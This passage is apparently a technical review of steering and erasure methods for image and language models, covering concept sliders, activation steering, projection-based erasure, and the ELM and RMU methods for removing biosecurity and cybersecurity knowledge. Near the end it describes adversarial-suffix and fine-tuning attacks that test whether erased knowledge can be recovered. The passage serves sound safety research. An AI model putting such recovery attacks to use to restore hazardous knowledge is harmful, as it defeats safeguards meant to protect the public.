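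In Ezra and colleagues' test, training a concept slider took 22 minutes, and each image then took 6.5 seconds to generate. FreeSliders needed no training but took 9.5 seconds per image. At those speeds, a trained slider takes less total time after about 440 images.

Ezra and colleagues also object to the CLIP change as a measure, because it compares the original with a single edited image. A slider can score well even if it does nothing over most of its range and then jumps. They measure the range between the two ends, the unevenness of the steps and the average distance from the original, and combine them as

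score = range / (1 + distance) + (1 − unevenness).

In tests of ten concepts per medium, FreeSliders scored 3.56 on images, 2.70 on video and 2.58 on audio, compared with 3.11, 2.29 and 2.20 for Concept Sliders. On images, FreeSliders led mainly because it had a wider range (2.85 against 2.54), though results for individual concepts varied by more than that gap. Concept Sliders had slightly more even steps.

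An attribute stops changing at some strength (α or η), which varies by concept. Equal increases in strength also change the image by different amounts. Ezra and colleagues generate test images at 13 strengths, look for the point where the concept stops growing relative to the damage to the image, and respace the steps up to that point. This raised Concept Sliders' score on images from 2.26 to 3.11, a larger gain than switching to FreeSliders. The procedure takes 31 minutes, longer than training a slider.

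*TADA! Tuning Audio Diffusion Models through Activation Steering* (Staniszewski, Zaleska and colleagues, 2026) compared Concept Sliders and FreeSliders with activation steering on the music generator Ace-Step. It measured how much of a concept, such as piano or a faster tempo, each method added for a given amount of change to the track. Concept Sliders scored 0.086 and FreeSliders 0.079, a difference within the margin of error. Adding a fixed vector to the activations scored 0.075 when applied in every cross-attention layer and 0.104 when applied in only the two layers that mattered most for musical concepts. Concept Sliders did 21 percent worse when restricted to those two layers, so an adapter seems to need changes spread over more of the network.

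Chen and colleagues tested the direction of the light, measured as the difference in brightness between the right and left sides of the image. They tried five strengths for each of 553 prompts and counted how often the light moved consistently in the intended direction. They used the official Concept Sliders on SDXL, and for FLUX they trained their own adapter toward a text difference.

| Method | SDXL | FLUX.1-dev |
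|---|---|---|
| Adapter trained on a text difference | 33.5% | 9.6% |
| FreeSliders | 26.2% | 98.2% |
| Chen and colleagues' adapter, trained on measured light | 98.9% | 99.8% |

Lighting direction is hard to control with words, and neither text-based method controlled it on SDXL. On FLUX, the text difference contained the necessary information, because FreeSliders could use it. The adapter barely learned it, but an adapter of the same design succeeded when trained on the measurement, so the weakness was probably in the training and not in the low-rank form. Gandikota and colleagues describe their FLUX version as experimental.

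### Signed adapters in an image-editing transformer

FLUX.1 Kontext, a transformer released in 2025, edits an existing image according to a written instruction. *LoRA Direction Extraction for Controllable Light Toggling in FLUX.1 Kontext* (Golenderov, Mazyar and colleagues, 2026) trained adapters for it that switch lamps on and off in pictures of rooms, using only about 320 pairs of images, around 90 percent of them synthetic.

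For the adapter that switches lamps on, they run the model on the same noisy input at strengths +s and −s and compute

Δ = (v(+s) − v(−s)) / 2s,

where v is the predicted velocity. To a first approximation, the original model's contribution cancels, and Δ is the direction that the adapter adds. They compute it once for switching the lamp on (Δ_on) and once for the reverse edit of the same scene (Δ_off). The extra loss ‖Δ_on + Δ_off‖² then pushes the two directions to be opposites. The rest of the training resembles Gandikota and colleagues' loss for image pairs, with the adapter at positive strength for one image and negative strength for the other. Using the unmodified model as the reference point gave worse results, because that model doesn't reliably understand what switching on a lamp should do to a room.

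Golenderov and colleagues also tried reversing the same adapter to switch lamps off, but quality dropped sharply. A lit lamp hides shadows and washes out colours, and the model has to reconstruct both when the lamp goes off. The researchers therefore trained a separate adapter for switching lamps off and used the negative strength only during training.

On a combined score from 0 to 1, their adapters reached 0.608 for switching lamps on and 0.531 for switching them off, compared with 0.591 and 0.518 for LightLab, a specialised method trained on far more data. These leads are small, and the reported averages are consistent with test sets of only 13 and 16 images. The researchers also chose the score's weights by hand, and 40 percent of the score comes from ratings by the language model GPT-5.5. For physical plausibility, GPT-5.5 rated the adapters' results only 1.7 and 1.2 out of 5.

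Adjustable strength has become a common aim in instruction-based editing. *SliderEdit++* (2026) traces several approaches back to Concept Sliders, including adapters that suppress one instruction at a time and models that take the strength as an extra input. *FlowSlider* (2026) needs no training and scales a change in the velocity. When it turned a shiny compass into a rusted one, the image remained plausible up to a strength of about 4 and had severe faults at 10. When it turned a rabbit into a cat, the change was complete at strength 1, and higher strengths added nothing.

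## Steering vectors, from language models to image generators

A concept slider shifts the activations by an amount that depends on the input, while a steering vector adds the same shift every time. If h is the activation at a chosen layer and s is the steering vector, the program replaces h with

h + αs.

The strength α works like a slider's setting, and a negative value steers the output away from the concept. Researchers developed this method on language models, mostly in 2023, and others then applied it to image generators. Versions of the method differ mainly in how they compute s and where they add it.

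### A vector from one pair of prompts

Each layer of a transformer adds its output to the activation it received, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, add one more vector to this total. Their method, Activation Addition, needs only two short prompts that differ in the concept, such as "Love" and "Hate". The program pads the shorter prompt until both have the same number of tokens, runs the model on each, and records the activations entering a chosen layer. The steering vector is the difference:

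s = h₊ − h₋

This gives one vector for each token position in the pair. The program multiplies these vectors by α, adds them to the activations at the start of the user's prompt, and runs the remaining layers as usual. Attention carries the effect to later tokens. GPT-2 normally continued "I hate you because" with an insult, but adding the "Love" minus "Hate" vector changed the continuation to a declaration of love.

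Unlike Dathathri and colleagues' method, Activation Addition needs no gradients, and the user can compute a vector once and keep it.

Turner and colleagues used a steering vector to push GPT-2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, toward the topic of weddings. Adding the vector at layer 6, where it worked best, raised the share of texts containing wedding-related words from about 2 percent to over 90 percent. The effect was already present at the first layer and declined after layer 6. Vectors made from other single words, except "art", had smaller effects, making texts on the chosen topic 5 to 20 percent more frequent. The method also reduced the average toxicity score of OPT, a 6.7-billion-parameter model, from 0.134 to 0.112, but made its text less fluent.

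### Averages over many pairs

"Love" and "Hate" differ in more than sentiment, and a vector made from one pair contains all the other differences too. Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues, in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023), reduce this noise by averaging over hundreds of pairs:

s = (1/n) · Σᵢ (h₊ᵢ − h₋ᵢ)

In each pair, one example shows a behaviour and the other does not, such as a factual answer and a hallucinated one. Differences that vary from pair to pair tend to cancel, leaving the difference in behaviour that all the pairs share. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) repeats the procedure on models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. It takes the activations at each example's last token, because attention lets that token draw on everything before it. This produces one vector per layer, and the researchers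 then test each layer separately.

During generation, Rimsky and colleagues add the vector at every position after the user's prompt. They tested this method on Llama 2 Chat with multiple-choice questions about the model's behaviour. According to *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024), it worked for a range of behaviours, including refusing requests.

Andy Zou and colleagues introduced a broader set of methods in 2023 under the name representation engineering. One version computes a new vector for each input. As *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations* (Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues, 2025) summarises it, the program runs the model on a positive and a negative version of the current input x and adds the difference h₊(x) − h₋(x). This vector fits the input better than a fixed one, but every new input requires extra runs of the model. Zou and colleagues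 used such vectors to make Llama 2 chat models more accurate on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

### Why a fixed shift can fail

*Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* points out that a fixed shift is the same size however much of the behaviour the model already shows. Suppose an activation's component along s should be 5, but is 1 for one prompt and 4 for another. Adding 4 brings the first to 5 but the second to 8. The same α can therefore be too weak for some inputs and too strong for others.

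A vector can also fail or push slightly the wrong way. Some of the first vectors that Turner's group tried did not have the intended effect. Rodríguez and colleagues tested Activation Addition on Llama 3 8B with prompts that tend to provoke toxic text. A toxicity classifier flagged 5.57 percent of the outputs, compared with 5.80 percent without steering. When a language model judged the outputs instead, the rate rose slightly with steering, from 15.00 to 15.73 percent.

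A mean difference over many sentences did much better in the same test, with 1.38 percent by the classifier and 5.60 percent by the judge. Part of this improvement may come from steering many layers at once, which Activation Addition doesn't do.

### Matching the spread as well as the mean

Adding a mean difference moves every activation by the same distance. Rodríguez and colleagues observed that activations for toxic and non-toxic sentences differ in their spread as well as their mean, so a plain shift can push some of them outside the range that the model normally produces. Their method, Activation Transport, fits a straight line for each number in the activation:

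T(a) = ωa + β

The method finds ω and β by sorting the activation's values from texts with and without the concept, pairing the two sets in order, and fitting a line by least squares. Suppose an activation averages 2 without the concept, with a standard deviation of 1, and 5 with it, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The fitted line is T(a) = 5 + 0.5 × (a − 2). It moves a value of 4 to 6, while a plain shift moves it to 7, which is four standard deviations above the target mean.

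The user sets a strength λ between 0 and 1, and the program replaces each activation a with (1 − λ)a + λT(a), where T is the fitted map. At λ = 1, the activations should match those of texts with the concept. Because steering one layer changes the input to the next, the researchers fit the maps in layer order, with the earlier maps already in place.

The fitted line barely improved on the mean shift for toxicity, with 1.35 percent of Llama 3 8B's outputs flagged, compared with 1.38 percent. Its advantage is that its strength is more predictable. For each of seven topics, such as football and clouds, Rodríguez and colleagues fitted maps using 700 sentences about the topic and 700 about others. With the fitted line, the topic was strongest in Gemma 2 2B's output at about λ = 1, where the judge found it in 87 percent of the sentences. The mean shift needed a strength of about 2.5, and an older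 method, which takes its direction from a classifier, needed about 5.

The researchers then used the same procedure on FLUX.1-schnell and a distilled version of SDXL, two image generators that need only four sampling steps. They averaged the activations over all image positions when fitting the maps, then applied the maps at every position. They steered all the normalisation layers in SDXL's U-Net and the outputs of most residual layers in FLUX. For each style, such as watercolour or anime, they used 2,048 captions with and without a description of the style. On 512 new captions, steering raised the share of SDXL images that CLIP assigned to the chosen style from about 12 to about 95 percent. The images kept about 80 percent of their original similarity to the caption.

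Researchers also tested Activation Transport on prompts that asked for something to be absent, such as a pink elephant, which image generators often draw anyway. The method made the unwanted object appear less often and preserved more of the picture than the older classifier-based method, which removed the object only when applied strongly enough to destroy the rest of the image.

### Precomputed directions in the U-Net

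Image researchers had already found useful directions in a diffusion model's activations. In 2022, Mingi Kwon and colleagues reported that the U-Net's bottleneck, the middle layer where the image grid is smallest, works as a semantic latent space. Adding a suitable vector there changes an attribute, such as a smile, in a similar way across different images. They found these vectors by training a small network rather than by averaging. The network learned shifts that moved the image toward a text description, as measured by CLIP.

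Wang, Belkin and Wang (2026), in *General and Efficient Steering of Unconditional Diffusion*, use precomputed directions to replace the gradients of classifier guidance. They add a little noise to labelled photographs and record the U-Net's activations in the last block before the bottleneck, which worked better than the bottleneck itself. A classifier then learns to recognise one class from these activations, and the concept vector v is the direction in which its output changes most, on average, over the photographs. Computing v takes gradients through this small classifier, but only once, before any images are generated. During sampling, the program replaces the activation h with

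h + w‖h‖v,

where ‖h‖ is the length of h and w sets the strength. The program runs the U-Net with and without this push and exaggerates the difference, as in classifier-free guidance.

The vector is unreliable at high noise, where activations collected from noised photographs contain almost no information about the class. For these early steps, the researchers use the difference between two linear denoisers, one based on the mean and covariance of the class and the other on those of all images. Li and colleagues had used the same kind of denoiser to explain why classifier-free guidance works.

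On CIFAR-10, a separate classifier recognised the requested class in 96.6 percent of the images, compared with 86.0 percent for classifier guidance. FID was 41.4, compared with 47.0, and generating 16 images took 6.2 seconds, compared with 6.9. A method that follows the gradients of a classifier trained only on clean images reached 77.1 percent and took 101.7 seconds. The concept vectors reached 94.8 percent without any help in the early steps, so they account for most of the accuracy.

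The preparation also takes little computing time. It took about 15 minutes on a GPU for four ImageNet classes, compared with 46 days for Dhariwal and Nichol's classifier for images of the same size, though that classifier covers all 1,000 classes. Four bird species were much harder to steer toward, and the separate classifier recognised the intended species in only 14.1 percent of images on average.

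These vectors can mix attributes, as an age slider does without preservation terms. In the celebrity photographs that Wang and colleagues used, 97 percent of blond people were women, so the direction for "blond" also points toward "female". They compensated by adding a "male" vector, and 68.4 percent of the resulting images showed a blond man, compared with 46.7 percent for the gradient method.

### Subtracting a concept from cross-attention

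To erase a concept, the program can subtract its steering vector instead of adding it. *CASteer* (Gaintseva, Oncescu and colleagues, 2025) does this at the outputs of the cross-attention layers. To compute the vector, it generates images from pairs of prompts with and without the concept, such as "a picture of a man, baroque style" and "a picture of a man". It averages each layer's output over all image positions and all pairs, separately for the two kinds of prompt, and takes the difference between the two averages. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, it computes a separate vector for every layer and sampling step, using 50 prompt pairs for a character such as Snoopy and 210 for nudity.

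Subtracting a fixed amount would also alter images that don't contain the concept. Gaintseva and colleagues therefore scale each vector s to length 1 and measure how much of it is present at each image position, using the dot product s · h. The new activation is

h − β · max(s · h, 0) · s.

If s · h is 3, setting β = 1 removes the whole component and leaves 0. This is a projection, which some language-model researchers derive as the least disruptive way to erase a concept from activations. Gaintseva and colleagues use β = 2, which turns the 3 into −3 and keeps the length of h the same. If s · h is negative, the formula leaves h unchanged.

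Without this last condition, the edit is linear, so a developer can build it into the weights by replacing W, the final matrix of the cross-attention layer, with (I − βssᵀ)W. The weight change has rank 1, so the edit is equivalent to a very small low-rank adapter. Building it into the weights also requires using the same vector at every step. For SDXL, the researchers took such vectors from a distilled version that runs in a single step.

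On the prompts that Schramowski and colleagues had collected, a detector found 646 exposed body parts in images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 without steering and 7 with it. Nearly half of the 646 were bellies and armpits. FID on ordinary captions improved slightly, from 14.04 to 13.02. Erasing seven kinds of harmful content at once was harder. Steering with the average of seven vectors reduced the share of flagged images from 48.9 to 25.6 percent, slightly below the 27.0 percent for the best earlier method tested. Safe Latent Diffusion did better on hateful content, with 22.5 percent of images flagged, compared with 29.0 percent for steering.

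### Steering the text tokens of FLUX

FLUX uses joint attention instead of separate cross-attention. In many of its blocks, text and image tokens stay in two streams that exchange information through this joint attention. *SHIFT* (Konovalova, Idrisov and Alanov, 2026) steers the text stream at the output of these blocks. For each text position, it computes a separate vector by averaging the difference between activations with and without the concept over 20 pairs of prompts, or 135 for nudity. It computes these vectors only at the first sampling step and reuses them at every later step, which worked about as well as computing new ones each time. It also steers a second representation of the prompt, a single CLIP vector that influences every block.

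Two factors adjust the steering strength. The first is the similarity between the prompt and the concept's name, so an unrelated prompt receives little or no steering. The second comes from a linear classifier that estimates the probability p that the concept is still present in the activations. This factor equals p/(1 − p), apart from a small constant and an upper limit. Konovalova and colleagues introduce it only as a scaling factor, but it has the same form as the factor that Bayes' rule gives for ideal negative guidance.

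These are the numbers of exposed body parts that a detector found in each group's tests, both on Schramowski and colleagues' prompts:

| Method | Stable Diffusion 1.4, tested by Gaintseva and colleagues | FLUX.1-schnell, tested by Konovalova and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 646 | 612 |
| ESD | 121 | 426 |
| UCE | 182 | 364 |
| Kumari and colleagues' method | 838 | 342 |
| The testers' own steering method | 7 | 105 |

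On FLUX, steering reduced the count by 83 percent and UCE by 41 percent. FID on ordinary captions barely changed, from 31.63 to 31.91. Konovalova and colleagues' table includes a larger reduction for UCE on FLUX.1-dev, from 605 to 173, which comes from the EraseAnything paper. Kumar and colleagues' comparison contains the same figures, so the two tables probably report a single experiment.

Small details were harder to remove than nudity. At the highest strength tested, people still wore glasses in 52.2 percent of images, down from 93.2 percent, and smiled in 47.4 percent, down from 71.8 percent. Steering leaves the concept in the weights, as guidance does, so Konovalova and colleagues intend their method for hosted models. Adding the same vectors introduces a concept, and researchers also use this kind of steering to test whether an erased concept can return.

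### Fixed vectors in place of reinforcement learning

All these methods steer toward or away from one concept. Meral, Oktay and colleagues (2026), in *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering*, asked whether fixed vectors can also reproduce the much broader change made by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, an image model generates pictures, a program gives each one a score called the reward, and training changes the weights to make high scores more likely. This can teach a model to write requested words correctly or to draw the right objects in the right arrangement. Each prompt asks for different words or objects, so the change to the activations might depend heavily on the prompt.

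Meral and colleagues took publicly available models that other groups had tuned this way. For each one, they froze the original, untuned model and added steering vectors to the outputs of its transformer blocks. The vectors are the same for every prompt, every token and every starting noise. They differ only between blocks, between the text and image streams, between the runs with and without the prompt in classifier-free guidance, and between the first and second halves of sampling. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium (SD3.5-M) has 47 such block outputs, each 1,536 numbers wide, so the vectors contain

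47 × 1,536 × 2 × 2 = 288,768

parameters. The low-rank adapter from reinforcement learning has 18.8 million, about 65 times as many.

To fit the vectors, the researchers generate finished latents with the tuned model and add noise to them again. They run the tuned model and the steered original on the same noisy latent and adjust only the vectors s to reduce

L = ‖v_steered(xₜ, c, t) − v_tuned(xₜ, c, t)‖²,

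where v is the predicted velocity. This resembles the training of Erased Stable Diffusion, with a frozen teacher supplying the target. The fitting never uses the reward. It took at most 17 GPU-hours for each image model, and for text rendering 64 different prompts were enough.

The table gives the share of the tuned model's reward gain that the vectors recovered on test prompts. PickScore and HPSv2.1 are models that predict which images people prefer. The KL penalty keeps a model close to its original version during reinforcement learning.

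| Model | Reward | Averaged vectors | Fitted vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5-M | PickScore | 61.0% | 90.8% |
| SD3.5-M | PickScore, no KL penalty | 70.8% | 95.2% |
| SD3.5-M | Text rendering | 21.5% | 94.4% |
| SD3.5-M | Correct objects and arrangement | 12.2% | 95.9% |
| FLUX.1-dev | PickScore | 64.7% | 90.0% |
| FLUX.1-dev | HPSv2.1 | 79.0% | 96.3% |

For text rendering, the original model wrote the requested words exactly in 21.4 percent of images, the tuned model in 62.9 percent and the steered model in 60.2 percent. In two video models, steering recovered 89.8 and 111.9 percent of the gain from tuning. The share can exceed 100 percent because steering is fitted to imitate the tuned model's velocity, and the remaining differences can happen to raise the reward.

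The vectors also reproduced side effects of tuning, including reduced variety among images for the same prompt. On prompts for the PickScore reward, the tuned model kept 51.7 percent of the original variety and the steered model kept 52.2 percent.

### Why plain averaging does worse

The averaged vectors in the table are the usual kind of steering vector. Meral and colleagues ran the tuned and original models on the same noisy latents and averaged the difference at each block over tokens, prompts and noise levels.

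For PickScore, this average points in nearly the right direction but is too short. Lengthening it to match the fitted vectors raised the gain from 0.952 to 1.231 points, compared with 1.416 for the fitted vectors. For text rendering, the average points in the wrong direction. Lengthening it raised the gain from 0.074 to only 0.201, compared with 0.325 for the fitted vectors. With the part that lies along the average removed, the fitted vectors still produced a gain of 0.312.

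Averaging keeps only the part of the change that different inputs have in common. Meral and colleagues averaged the changes that the tuned models' adapters make and added the average to the original model. This closed 62.5 percent of the squared difference in velocity for PickScore but only 30.8 percent for text rendering, so most of what reinforcement learning did for text varied with the input. Fitting searches for any constant that makes the later layers produce similar output, even if it doesn't reproduce the varying changes inside the network, so it can find a vector that the average doesn't contain.

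### How a constant has prompt-specific effects

A fixed vector contains no information about which words to write. That information has to come from the prompt, through layers that the researchers left unchanged. In joint attention, an image position divides its attention between text tokens and other image positions. Let m be the share that goes to text. If steering adds the same vector δ to every text key, the ratio of text to image attention becomes

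m′/(1 − m′) = m/(1 − m) · exp(q · δ/√d),

where q is the query at that image position and d is the number of components in q. The factor depends on q, which differs between positions and between prompts. Suppose two positions each give 20 percent of their attention to the text. If q · δ/√d is 1 at the first and −1 at the second, the same vector raises the first share to about 40 percent and lowers the second to about 8 percent. The first position now takes in more of the text, whatever the text happens to be.

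Adding a constant to the text values also has an effect that depends on the prompt, because each position receives the constant in proportion to m. This proportionality is exact for one attention head if nothing else changes. In SD3.5-M, normalisation makes the shift differ between tokens, so the prompt can affect the result in other ways too.

In ordinary cross-attention, by contrast, a position attends only to text. Adding a constant to every key shifts all of that position's attention scores by the same amount, and the softmax cancels the shift. Meral and colleagues tested this on a video model with cross-attention. Adding a constant only to the input for the keys recovered 1 percent of the reward gain, while adding one to the whole text input recovered 95 percent.

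They also tested whether steering in SD3.5-M acts through the text keys and values that image positions read. When they replaced these in the steered model with those of the unsteered model, only 20.5 percent of the gain in text rendering and 10.5 percent of the gain in PickScore remained. The same replacement in the models tuned with reinforcement learning left 26.4 and 24.5 percent, so reinforcement learning and the fitted vectors act largely through the same route. When the model tuned for text rendering instead received keys and values from the original model steered for text rendering, it kept 95.2 percent of its gain.

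Where a vector is added can reverse its effect. At the guidance scale of 4.5 used here, the sampler multiplies a change in the prediction made with the prompt by 4.5 and a change in the prediction made without it by −3.5. The vectors for the run with the prompt raised PickScore by 1.500 points when used alone, slightly more than the full set did, while those for the run without the prompt lowered it by 1.335 points.

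### The limits of the reinforcement-learning result

The title of Meral and colleagues' paper goes further than their evidence. They show that fixed vectors are sufficient for most of the reward gain, but they don't claim in their discussion of limitations that the tuned models depend on such vectors. The averaging results suggest that, at least for text rendering, these models use changes that vary with the input. The small number of parameters also doesn't mean that reinforcement learning makes a low-rank change to the weights. When the researchers cut the tuned models' adapters to rank 1, only 43.1 percent of the PickScore gain and 62.8 percent of the text-rendering gain remained.

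A constant vector also has no general advantage over a small adapter. On the image models, a low-rank adapter with the same number of parameters, fitted in the same way, did about as well. Vectors can also recover most of the reward without fully copying the model. The text-rendering vectors recovered 94.4 percent of the reward gain but closed only 68.9 percent of the squared difference in velocity.

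Meral and colleagues also trained vectors from zero directly on the reward. These vectors achieved 103.6 percent of the tuned models' gain on PickScore and 104.6 percent on text rendering. The researchers take this as support for the hypothesis that reinforcement learning mainly steers a model toward things it can already do. All eight tuned models were trained with policy gradient methods, so other ways of training on a reward might behave differently.

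Fixed vectors worked less well when the model had to learn something new. The researchers invented six people, taught FLUX.1-dev to draw each one from ten pictures, and fitted vectors to the results. The vectors recovered 68 to 83 percent of the improvement in facial likeness, compared with 81 to 91 percent for an adapter of the same size. The steered images often had the right general appearance but showed a different person.

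## Erasure of Language Memory: the image method applied to text

Erasure by negative guidance spread from image generators to language models, the reverse of the path steering vectors took. Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues adapted Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) to text in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* (October 2024, last revised July 2025) and named the method Erasure of Language Memory (ELM). Their main goal was to remove knowledge that could help someone make biological weapons or attack computer systems. The edited model should lack this knowledge however a user asks for it, keep its other abilities, and still write fluent text when the topic comes up.

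### A prefix as a class label

Classifier-free guidance derives a classifier from an image model by comparing its predictions with and without a prompt. ELM does something similar with a prefix, a short text placed before a passage, so it needs no separately trained classifier or labeled passages. Let X be the passage and c a prefix such as "You are an expert in bioweapons". A language model can compute P(X | c), the probability of X after that prefix. By Bayes' rule, P(X | c) / P(X) is proportional to P(c | X) for a fixed prefix. The prefix therefore acts as a class label, and P(c | X) measures how much the passage looks like an expert's work.

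Let c₋ be the expert prefix and c₊ an alternative, such as "novice in bioweapons" or "expert in biology". The target is

P_new(X) ∝ P(X) · (P(X | c₊) / P(X | c₋))^η.

This is the concept slider's objective, with "novice" and "expert" in place of "old" and "young". Training applies it to one token at a time. For each possible next token w,

log p_new(w) = log p(w | text) + η[log p(w | c₊, text) − log p(w | c₋, text)],

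up to a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. (Because of that constant, the token-by-token version only approximates the formula for whole passages.) The frozen original model supplies all three probabilities.

Suppose a sentence about a virus can continue in only two ways, with a technical term or with the word "something". These probabilities are made up:

| | Technical term | "something" |
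|---|---|---|
| No prefix | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Novice prefix | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Expert prefix | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Novice divided by expert | 0.5 | 3 |
| Target at η = 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Target at η = 2 | 0.04 | 0.96 |

At η = 1, the technical term gets 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 and "something" gets 0.4 × 3 = 1.2. Dividing both by their sum, 1.5, gives 0.2 and 0.8.

Gandikota and colleagues chose η = 500 because lower values erased less. Taken literally, if one token's ratio is 10 percent higher than another's, the formula multiplies its probability relative to the other's by 1.1⁵⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10²⁰. The original probabilities then hardly matter, so the token with the higher ratio may make no sense in the sentence.

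### The three losses

As in ESD, a frozen copy of the model acts as the teacher for a tuned copy. The tuned copy reads passages about the unwanted topic, without any prefix, and learns to predict the target distribution at each position. The erasing loss is the cross-entropy

L_erase = −Σ p_new(w) · log p_tuned(w | text),

summed over all possible next tokens w. It is lowest when the two distributions match. For biosecurity the researchers used 5,000 passages of up to 700 characters, and for cybersecurity 1,000.

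The retention loss has the same form but uses harmless text, and its target is the original model's unaltered prediction. The third loss is for fluency. The program takes a prompt about the unwanted topic, adds a stock remark that the topic is harmful and that it would be better to discuss something else, and lets the original model continue under guidance away from the expert prefix. The tuned copy then trains only on the newly generated tokens, so it doesn't learn to produce the harmful prompt. The total is a weighted sum:

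L = λ₁L_erase + λ₂L_retain + λ₃L_fluency

Gandikota and colleagues train low-rank adapters of rank 4 on early layers, because previous research had traced much of a model's factual knowledge to its early and middle layers. In Zephyr-7B, a 7-billion-parameter chat model, layers 4 to 7 worked best. Higher ranks brought no clear benefit. Tuning the layers without a rank limit erased slightly more, but accuracy on general knowledge was 45.2 percent, against 56.6 percent with the adapters.

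The researchers also removed each loss in turn. Without the retention loss, general knowledge fell to 23.6 percent, about what guessing would give. Without the fluency loss, the model wrote gibberish about the erased topic. They also replaced the erasing target with a random one. Biosecurity accuracy then stayed at 57.9 percent, compared with 29.7 percent for the full method, so the contrast between novice and expert matters. For cybersecurity, the random target worked almost as well as the full method, with accuracy of 28.7 percent compared with 27.2 percent.

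### Results against an activation-based method

The main comparison is with Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), from *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024). RMU works on the activations of one early layer. Its developers pick a random vector u of length 1, keep it fixed, and train the model to reduce

‖h_tuned(hazardous) − k · u‖² + λ‖h_tuned(harmless) − h_original(harmless)‖²,

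where h is the activation at a token and k is a scale that makes the target unusually long. The first term pushes activations on hazardous text toward a large, meaningless vector that later layers can't process properly. The second keeps activations on harmless text where they were. A steering vector usually points toward or away from a concept, whereas u has nothing to do with the topic, and RMU trains the push into the weights.

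Both groups tested their methods on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge, and on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge. Each question has four options, so guessing gives 25 percent. These are Gandikota and colleagues' results, in percent:

| Model | Version | Biosecurity | Cybersecurity | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | Original | 64.4 | 44.3 | 58.5 |
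| | RMU | 30.5 | 27.3 | 57.5 |
| | ELM | 29.7 | 27.2 | 56.6 |
| Mistral-7B | Original | 67.6 | 44.3 | 59.7 |
| | RMU | 33.5 | 28.7 | 27.1 |
| | ELM | 28.7 | 26.4 | 55.4 |
| Llama3-8B | Original | 71.2 | 45.3 | 62.1 |
| | RMU | 49.4 | 37.0 | 40.1 |
| | ELM | 33.3 | 26.6 | 57.2 |
| Llama3-70B | Original | 82.4 | 54.8 | 77.7 |
| | ELM | 33.7 | 28.2 | 75.2 |

On Llama3-8B, ELM removed about 82 percent of the biosecurity accuracy above chance and RMU about 47 percent, and ELM damaged general knowledge far less. The two methods performed almost equally on Zephyr-7B, the only model for which Gandikota and colleagues could download a version edited by RMU's developers. For the other models they searched for RMU's settings themselves, and they may not have found the best ones. RMU's developers reported much better results on two larger models of their own choosing. On Yi-34B, for example, biosecurity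 accuracy fell from 75.3 to 30.7 percent, while general knowledge fell only from 72.6 to 70.6. In *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026) used RMU to lower biosecurity accuracy on Llama3-8B to 25.0 percent, below ELM's 33.2, but again with a large loss of general knowledge.

ELM's clearest advantage on Zephyr-7B is fluency. Gandikota and colleagues had each model write about the erased topic and measured how hard the text was for a second language model to predict, with lower scores being better. The original model scored 6.0, ELM scored 10.9, and RMU, which mostly produced gibberish, scored 24.8. But the measure is imperfect, because repetitive text is also easy to predict. On Llama3-8B, both edited models scored better than the original.

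ELM was also tested on erasing the Harry Potter novels from Llama-2-7B Chat. Accuracy on questions about the books fell from 66.4 to 38.3 percent with ELM, compared with 51.0 percent after RMU and 58.6 percent after a 2023 method developed for this task. ELM worked best here too, but more of the knowledge remained than in the biosecurity tests.

The edited models' fluent answers don't always look like ignorance. When prompted about vaccine development, one model generated a reply that the subject sounded too dangerous to pursue, which is an unlikely answer from a model with no knowledge of the subject. The reply probably comes from the stock sentence in the fluency training. But deflection can't explain all of the results. The researchers left out the fluency loss for two larger models, Qwen2.5-32B and Llama3-70B, and biosecurity accuracy was still only 32.7 and 32.1 percent.

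### Probes and attacks

A model might keep knowledge that it no longer uses in its answers. To check, Gandikota and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict the correct answer from a layer's activations. In models erased with ELM or RMU, the probes did little better than chance at any layer. This result doesn't rule out knowledge stored in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

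On text about the erased topic, ELM and RMU both make the early layers' activations unusually large or small. Their size returns to normal in the middle layers with ELM but stays abnormal through the last layer with RMU, which may be why the model's text is less fluent after RMU.

The researchers then searched for adversarial prompts with a program that adds 20 tokens to a question and keeps changing them to make a harmful answer more likely. It got harmful answers from the original models within 200 steps, but not from ELM, even after more than 5,000. A second, faster attack also failed. The paper illustrates these results with individual examples and gives no success rate over a large set of prompts.

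Retraining was more effective. When the researchers fine-tuned the edited Zephyr-7B on the passages they had used to erase biosecurity knowledge, accuracy rose from 29.7 to 42.2 percent, recovering about a third of the accuracy lost to erasure. Cybersecurity accuracy rose only from 27.2 to 29.4 percent. Some of the biosecurity gain may be new learning, because the passages come from papers that the question writers had used.

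### What changed in the move from images

ESD trains a noise prediction with squared error, while ELM trains a probability distribution over tokens with cross-entropy. The underlying arithmetic is the same, because adding and subtracting noise predictions corresponds to multiplying and dividing probabilities. A language model outputs token probabilities directly, so ELM doesn't need to convert between scores and noise.

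The training material changed more. ESD needs only the concept's name and samples that the model generates itself, but ELM needs a text corpus. A name is enough to make an image model produce images in Van Gogh's style, but knowledge of biosecurity consists of many separate facts, and a short prompt would probably bring up few of them. ESD also has no loss for preserving other concepts and relies on its choice of layers to limit damage to them.

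The fluency loss has no counterpart in ESD. After a diffusion model moves away from a concept, its many remaining denoising steps pull the result back toward a realistic picture. A language model can't revise a token after writing it, so a nonsensical word becomes part of the context for everything that follows.

Erasure of Language Memory keeps the rest of the image method: a frozen teacher, a contrast between the model's own predictions under different conditions, a strength parameter η, and a permanent change to the weights.

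### Image models that generate tokens

Some image generators now work like language models. A transformer predicts the image one visual token at a time, with each token representing a small patch. Negative guidance for these models has to act on token probabilities, as it does in ELM.

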